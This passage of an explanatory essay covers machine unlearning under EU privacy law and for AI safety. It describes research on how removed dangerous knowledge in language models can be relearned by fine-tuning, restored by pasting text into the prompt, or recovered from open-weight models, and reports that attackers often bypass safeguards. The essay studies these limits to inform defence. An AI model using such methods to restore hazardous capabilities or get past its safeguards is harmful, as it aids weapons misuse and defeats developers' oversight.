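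This test is based on what people can get out of a model. A model trained on Susan's phone number could pass if nobody could realistically recover the number. An output filter alone would probably not be enough, because the first condition concerns the model itself.

The EDPB also considered what happens if the training was unlawful. If the model still contains personal data and the same company later uses it, regulators must judge from the circumstances whether that use is also unlawful. If another company deploys the model, regulators should consider whether that company appropriately checked how the developer trained it. If the developer has made the model anonymous, the GDPR does not apply to its later operation, which the unlawful training should therefore not affect.

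That last scenario weakens the argument from consent somewhat. A developer that used Susan's data unlawfully might be able to keep the model without retraining it if it can show that nobody can recover the data. It could still face penalties for the original training. Regulators can fine the developer, order it to erase some or all of the dataset, or require it to retrain the model, according to CMS's *EDPB Opinion 28/2024*. Kagan, a lawyer at Fox Rothschild, adds that they can order it to delete the model itself where that would be proportionate.

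EU lawmakers may soon explicitly allow suppression for sensitive data, such as health information. The GDPR generally prohibits processing such data, with narrow exceptions, but a developer that scrapes the web will collect some of it unintentionally. The European Commission has proposed a new exception in its Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to the EU's digital laws. As ztfr.eu's *The Digital Omnibus and AI* explains, a developer would have to avoid collecting sensitive data and erase any it collected anyway. If erasure would take disproportionate effort, the developer would instead have to protect the data and keep it out of outputs and away from third parties.

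The member states agreed on their own version in the Council of the EU on 21 October 2026. According to *Daten-Omnibus* (2026), a summary by the German news site KIberblick, a company that finds sensitive data must delete it, and may instead keep it out of outputs only if deletion is technically impossible. If the legal text is as strict as that summary, the difference from the Commission's proposal could matter a lot, because retraining a large model without Susan's medical history would be disproportionate by most standards but is technically possible.

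None of this is law yet. The Council still has to negotiate with the European Parliament, which KIberblick expects to settle its position in February 2027. The camps in the Parliament were still far apart in early October, according to *EU-Staaten entscheiden über Cookie-Banner, KI-Training und Co* (Ströbele Romero, 2026). The privacy group noyb objects to the Council's entire version and complains of "massive loopholes for AI" (*AI*, 2026). Even if the exception became law, it would not cover Susan's phone number, because a phone number is personal data but not sensitive data under the GDPR.

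### Reasonable best efforts

Cooper and colleagues doubt that unlearning will improve much soon, so they ask judges and regulators to decide what counts as reasonable best efforts. A regulator might expect a company to remove specific training data and suppress related information. If the model still produced something close to Susan's data afterward, the regulator would focus on whether the company had taken reasonable steps, rather than seek a massive fine.

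The Commission's proposal is close to this, since it excuses a developer from erasure when it would take disproportionate effort. The EDPB's test for anonymity is stricter. It considers the means an attacker would reasonably use, but if a developer tries hard to prevent extraction and fails, its model still contains personal data.

There is a good case for the paper's standard. No current method can guarantee that a useful model will never output something resembling Susan's data, and a rule that requires such a guarantee gives companies little reason to take the steps they can.

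Developers partly control how much effort deletion takes. A company that did not prepare for structural removal before training can later truthfully say that removing Susan's data would be very expensive. Under a best-efforts standard, the company would benefit from that choice unless regulators also asked what it did before training. Hutson and colleagues raise a related concern that incomplete technical fixes could replace real accountability. They argue that unlearning may satisfy the letter of privacy law but not its spirit, and would use it alongside measures such as collecting less data.

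Susan also cannot check whether the company did anything to the model, and the company has a reason to do little. Lin and colleagues note that the photo app Everalbum and the face recognition company Clearview AI kept personal data after people had asked them to delete it. Thorough removal from a model also tends to reduce its accuracy. In their mathematical model of this conflict, the company chooses ε, and the loss in performance is proportional to the square of the share of data deleted and inversely proportional to ε.

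The auditor cannot observe ε, so it has to run statistical tests. In the model, a single failed test is enough to find the company in breach, so more testing catches more offenders but also produces more false accusations. Suppose each test has a 20% chance of catching a company that ignored its deletion requests. Ten independent tests would then catch it about 89% of the time. But if each test also has a 1% chance of wrongly failing a company that complied, that company would fail at least one of the ten almost 10% of the time.

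Lin and colleagues find that audits are more cost-effective when the auditor discloses the inspection policy in advance. They also find that an auditor may do best to inspect less intensively as deletion requests increase, because companies then delete data less thoroughly and are easier to catch. Both results are theoretical and assume a simpler training problem than that of large neural networks, so they are only a rough guide for chatbots.

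A best-efforts standard may make part of the auditor's job easier, because the audit can focus on what the company did. If the company retrained the model or used structural removal, an auditor with access to the dataset and the training log can check whether Susan's records went into the current model. If the company only suppressed her data, the auditor has to keep trying to extract it, and a failed attempt may just mean that the auditor didn't find the right prompt.

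## Safety: removing dangerous knowledge from a model

In May 2024 a group of experts led by Yoshua Bengio published an interim International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI for the AI Seoul Summit. They wrote that "machine unlearning" can help remove capabilities that people could use to make explosives or biological and chemical weapons, or to carry out cyberattacks. Cooper and colleagues cite this claim as a notable example of what people expect from unlearning.

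Later publications in the series are more cautious about what any single safeguard can do. According to the International AI Safety Report's *Second Key Update* (2025), developers now combine safeguards in training, deployment and monitoring, so that one failure does less damage. Sophisticated attackers given ten attempts still got past safeguards about half the time. According to Heise's *AI Safety Report 2026*, the 2026 edition finds that technical safeguards are improving but can still be bypassed, particularly in open-weight models.

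When unlearning is used for safety, the aim is that the model can't help with a weapon. It hardly matters whose text the model learned from, whereas in the copyright and privacy cases someone objects to the use of particular data.

### Where dangerous knowledge begins

Some data is dangerous in itself, such as the molecular structure of the smallpox virus, and a developer can try to find and delete it. But Cooper and colleagues argue that much dangerous knowledge is latent, meaning that a model can derive it from harmless or useful texts. In their example, a high school chemistry curriculum contains enough to derive the formulas of toxic molecules. Deleting all of high school chemistry would prevent this, but few people would want the resulting model.

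This is the Spiderman problem with higher stakes, though the chemistry example may overstate it. Cooper and colleagues acknowledge that a formula is not enough to produce a molecule, and the knowledge that would help someone most is probably more specialised. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) suspect that scientific and engineering knowledge of this kind is precise and comes from only a small share of training documents. If so, removing the specialised texts could be useful even if the boundary is rough and school chemistry stays in.

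### Putting the knowledge back through the prompt

A user can also supply the missing knowledge by pasting a passage about the forgotten subject into the prompt. The model can then reason with it, perhaps as well as if it had never undergone unlearning. *UnUnlearning* (Shumailov, Hayes and colleagues, 2024) calls this "ununlearning" and concludes that even exact unlearning cannot control what a model produces, so developers will still need to filter content. Five of its nine authors also co-wrote the critique.

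O'Brien and colleagues tested this on models that had never been trained on the subject. They asked the models 1,000 multiple-choice questions based on abstracts of biology papers, with and without the abstract in the prompt. The models did well when the prompt included the abstract.

This matters less when users could find and understand the information on their own. O'Brien and colleagues point out that if a model needs a search tool to find the information, a person could use the same tool without the model. Their argument is weaker when the user cannot understand the text, because language models are good at explaining difficult passages.

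### Harmless answers and harmful uses

The fourth mismatch is between a model and how people use its outputs. Cooper and colleagues imagine a user who already has a recipe for a toxic molecule and asks the model to explain the parts they don't understand. Another user might lack only one piece of information, such as the details of a single chemical reaction. The model's answer could be innocuous by itself and still complete the plan.

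"Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think" makes a similar point about systems that suggest new drugs. These systems are supposed to reduce the expertise that drug discovery requires, but only laboratory experiments and human trials can establish whether a suggested molecule is safe.

As with parodies, neither an unlearning method nor an output filter can predict what the user will do, but the same is true of a chemistry textbook. The fourth mismatch is a good argument against promises that unlearning will prevent misuse, but a much weaker one against the claim that unlearning makes misuse harder.

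### Damage to other knowledge

The fifth mismatch, which the 2025 revision added, is that unlearning can have unintended consequences. Removing or suppressing one set of facts may change how a model answers questions about other facts, and Cooper and colleagues warn that these effects may not be predictable.

Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, measured such damage in an experiment that used medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject and biology as a neighbouring subject worth keeping. They trained a model with about one billion parameters on data that excluded most medical documents, then applied RMU, the suppression method that scrambles a model's internal signals on an unwanted subject. They measured error on exam questions, which is higher when a model gives the correct answers a lower probability. Compared with a model trained on everything, this model's error was higher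 by 4.69 on medicine, 1.13 on biology and 0.16 on general subjects.

So unlearning noticeably hurt the model's performance in biology but had very little effect on more distant subjects. At the level of whole subjects, the damage seems more predictable than the fifth mismatch suggests.

### What the standard test measures

Most of this research relies on the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP), a set of 3,668 multiple-choice questions on biosecurity, cybersecurity and chemical security. *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) introduced it together with RMU. Earlier tests of hazardous capabilities were private and narrow, according to *Exploration Hacking* (2026), and a public one would let more researchers work on the problem. The questions are proxies, covering knowledge related to weapons that is not itself supposed to be hazardous.

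Xu and colleagues report that RMU reduced the accuracy of Zephyr-7B, an open language model, on the biology and cybersecurity questions while largely preserving its score on MMLU, a broad exam in school and university subjects. A later method, ReGLU, lowered average accuracy on the two hazardous subjects to 35.1% and kept at least 95% of the original MMLU score. Researchers still judge new methods this way. For example, *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* (2026) reports accuracy on WMDP and on MMLU topics close to biosecurity and cybersecurity.

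A lower WMDP score shows that the model picks the right answer less often when asked directly. The score is a useful but fairly crude measure. O'Brien and colleagues found that always choosing the longest answer gets 46% of the biology questions right, compared with 25% for random guessing among four options. A model could therefore score well above chance without knowing any biology. They dropped the questions that three other models could answer from the options alone, which left 868 questions, and also built a version in which the model rates each answer separately.

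WMDP has limits that better questions would not fix. Xu and colleagues note that it measures question answering rather than harmful action. Cooper and colleagues add that its multiple-choice format leaves no room for the open-ended reasoning involved in ununlearning. WMDP also provides no retrained model for comparison, so researchers cannot tell from a low score whether the knowledge is absent or only suppressed. They have often recovered knowledge that unlearning methods had suppressed.

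### Filtering the training data

Cooper and colleagues forecast that unlearning is unlikely to improve much soon. We can check this forecast against two results published before the paper's October 2025 revision and several from 2026.

Developers can also keep dangerous material out of the training data from the start. This is like retraining from scratch, except that the forget set is deleted before the first training run. O'Brien and colleagues trained several language models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens each. Their filter flagged documents with at least two terms from a list of biological-threat keywords. One version deleted every flagged document. In another, a small classifier reviewed the flagged documents during the last phase of training and put the harmless ones back. The keyword list alone removed 8.42% of the documents in the main phase, and the classifier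 used less than 1% of the computing power used for training.

When the models had to rate each answer separately, the filtered ones did no better than chance on the biothreat questions. O'Brien and colleagues saw no loss of unrelated abilities. They then tried to train the knowledge back in. The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 training steps on about 300 million tokens of relevant text, more than ten times as much as models protected only after training could withstand.

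That is a large improvement, though O'Brien and colleagues say that 300 million tokens is not much in absolute terms. They think getting good data may be the harder part for an attacker. Li and colleagues spent over $200,000 on the WMDP datasets and tests, which cover only the harmless proxy.

Filtering does not solve the boundary problem. O'Brien and colleagues deliberately left it aside and used WMDP's biology questions as their target. The filter was also imprecise. Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) note in *Beyond Data Filtering* that when the classifier caught 98% of the hazardous documents, only 44% of the documents it flagged were hazardous. A developer might have wanted to keep the other 56%.

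Filtering training data also seems to work for knowledge but not for behaviour. When other researchers filtered out toxic text, the models sometimes became easier to manipulate. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a model needs precise facts to help with a pathogen, but not to be abusive.

In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) removed individual tokens from the training data rather than whole documents, so a mostly harmless page could lose a dangerous passage and keep the rest. They also used medicine as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge. Their largest model, with 1.8 billion parameters, was only as good at predicting medical text as an unfiltered model trained with one seven-thousandth of the computing power. When they filtered whole documents instead, the equivalent figure was about one-thirtieth. The token-filtered model scored around chance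 on two medical exams, with no noticeable loss in biology or other subjects.

Glarou and Jaggi's results are less encouraging about biology. In their billion-parameter models, token filtering raised the error on biology by 1.01, almost as much as RMU did. They measured the probability the model assigned to the right answer, which can fall without changing which option the model picks, so both findings could be true.

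Rathi and Radford also tested whether a model that lacks knowledge of a subject can still learn to refuse questions about it. Their token-filtered models learned to refuse medical questions better than the unfiltered model did.

Glarou and Jaggi's own method adds suppression to filtering. After every 50 ordinary training steps, they took one step that made the model worse at predicting some of the deleted medical documents. Bringing their largest model up to the unfiltered model's level on medical text then took 2.09 million tokens of medical articles, compared with 0.10 million after filtering alone. The advantage over filtering grew from about 3-fold in their smallest model to 20-fold in the largest. But 2.09 million tokens is only about 0.01% of the text the model was trained on, so the barrier was still low. (These figures are not comparable with those of O'Brien and colleagues, who used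 larger models and a different measure of recovery.)

Filtering has had mixed results in protein models too. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, found that removing viral proteins from the training data weakened models on those proteins and left performance on other proteins largely intact. The effect was stronger in larger models, but it was not durable against someone with modest computing resources and the relevant data.

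### Training a fresh model on an unlearned one

Filtering requires someone to sort the whole training dataset. A second approach starts from a model that already has the unwanted knowledge and uses distillation, in which a "student" model learns to imitate the outputs of a "teacher".

Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, first showed that a model can retain knowledge that its outputs don't reveal. They trained one small model on English and Korean and another on English alone. They then trained the bilingual model until its outputs matched those of the English-only model almost perfectly. When they taught both models Korean, the formerly bilingual one learned it much faster. A new model with random parameters, trained to produce the same outputs, learned Korean about as slowly as the English-only model.

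Two models that behaved almost identically differed greatly in what they could quickly relearn. This is probably the clearest experimental support for the third mismatch, that a model is not equivalent to its outputs.

It also suggested a remedy. Lee and colleagues suppressed the unwanted knowledge in a model and then trained a fresh student on its outputs. The student learned the wanted behaviour but was much slower to relearn the rest. Since training a student from nothing is expensive, they also tried damaging the suppressed model only partly and repairing it by distillation. The student's starting parameters were:

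(1 − α) × suppressed parameters + α × β × random noise

The student starts as an exact copy of the suppressed model when α is 0, and from scratch when α and β are both 1. A higher α makes the knowledge harder to relearn but requires more computing power for the repair. At its strongest, the method produced a model as resistant to relearning as one retrained on perfectly filtered data, and used 60–80% of the computing power. It needed labels for only 0.01% of the training data.

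Those results come from small models and simple subjects, Korean and arithmetic. On WMDP, with the open model Gemma-2-2B, the method again made the knowledge harder to relearn, but it lowered the MMLU score by 4.88% on average, and other methods achieved a similar trade-off. Lee and colleagues suspect they distilled too little, since they used text amounting to only 0.015% of the original training data. A large developer could test this, and many developers already distil their models to make them cheaper to run.

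Distillation reduces the work of labelling, but someone still has to decide what counts as dangerous. The student learns to imitate the suppressed model, including any damage to its knowledge of other subjects. The unwanted data can also still influence the student through the teacher, so distillation isn't removal in the strict sense. That might be acceptable for weapons knowledge, but it doesn't address Susan's complaint about consent.

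The forecast is therefore more accurate for changes to a finished model than for safeguards built into training. In Glarou and Jaggi's tests, adding RMU after training made the medical knowledge at most about one and a half times as hard to restore as filtering alone, and this did not improve much with size. Filtering and distillation did considerably better, so a policymaker who expected little from any technical method because of the forecast would have been misled. But neither approach prevents ununlearning or the misuse of harmless answers.

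### One tool among several

Cooper and colleagues recommend treating unlearning as one tool among many, alongside measures such as acceptable use policies and licences. Experiments by O'Brien and colleagues support this. They combined filtering with circuit breaking, a suppression method that disrupts how the model processes harmful material. Circuit breaking stopped models from using dangerous passages in the prompt, which filtering could not do. The combination did best across the attacks they tried, but it failed when they used two kinds of attack together.

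They also recommend judging the whole system. A company that hosts its own model has some protection against ununlearning because it can screen prompts and answers. It could even use ununlearning deliberately. O'Brien and colleagues suggest leaving sensitive knowledge out of the model and giving vetted users access through a separate database. Shilov and colleagues' method would allow something similar. During training, it confines knowledge of a subject to designated parameters that the developer can later delete, so one training run could yield a full model for trusted users and a restricted one for everyone else.

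An open-weight model comes without the developer's filters, and once it is released there is "no way to implement a wholesale rollback of all existing copies", as the 2025 edition of the international report puts it. According to the Second Key Update, open-weight models were less than a year behind the leading closed ones in November 2025. Removing knowledge is therefore most valuable in open-weight models, where the removal also has to withstand the most tampering.

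### "Everything but X"

The third recommendation is not to expect a model that can do "everything but X". Cooper and colleagues borrow an argument from the computer scientist Ed Felten, who calls this hope the "Fallacy of the Almost-General-Purpose Computer". A personal computer is useful because it can run almost any program. Nobody has a simple and reliable way to block only the programs that infringe copyright or invade privacy without giving up much of that flexibility. A device as limited as a toaster can't design a bioweapon, but it also can't do most of what makes a computer useful.

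The comparison fits some abilities better than others. A model's ability to reason about chemistry is general in Felten's sense, and a user can apply it to new material through the prompt, much as they can load a new program onto a computer. Factual knowledge is easier to separate. Rathi and Radford's model did no better than chance on medical exams but performed normally in other subjects. That is close to "everything but medicine", at least for a small model that nobody has tampered with.

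A barrier can also be worth having even if some people get past it. The US executive order that Cooper and colleagues quote, since rescinded, addressed AI "substantially lowering the barrier of entry for non-experts" to weapons. Non-experts are the most likely to give up if restoring the knowledge takes specialised data and skill. Cooper and colleagues accept that unlearning can make some unsafe outputs less likely, but argue that it offers no guarantee.

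For a hosted model, this seems a good reason to use unlearning. But with an open-weight model, one skilled person could restore the knowledge and publish the result for anyone to download. The barrier would have to stop the most capable person willing to do that, rather than the average user.
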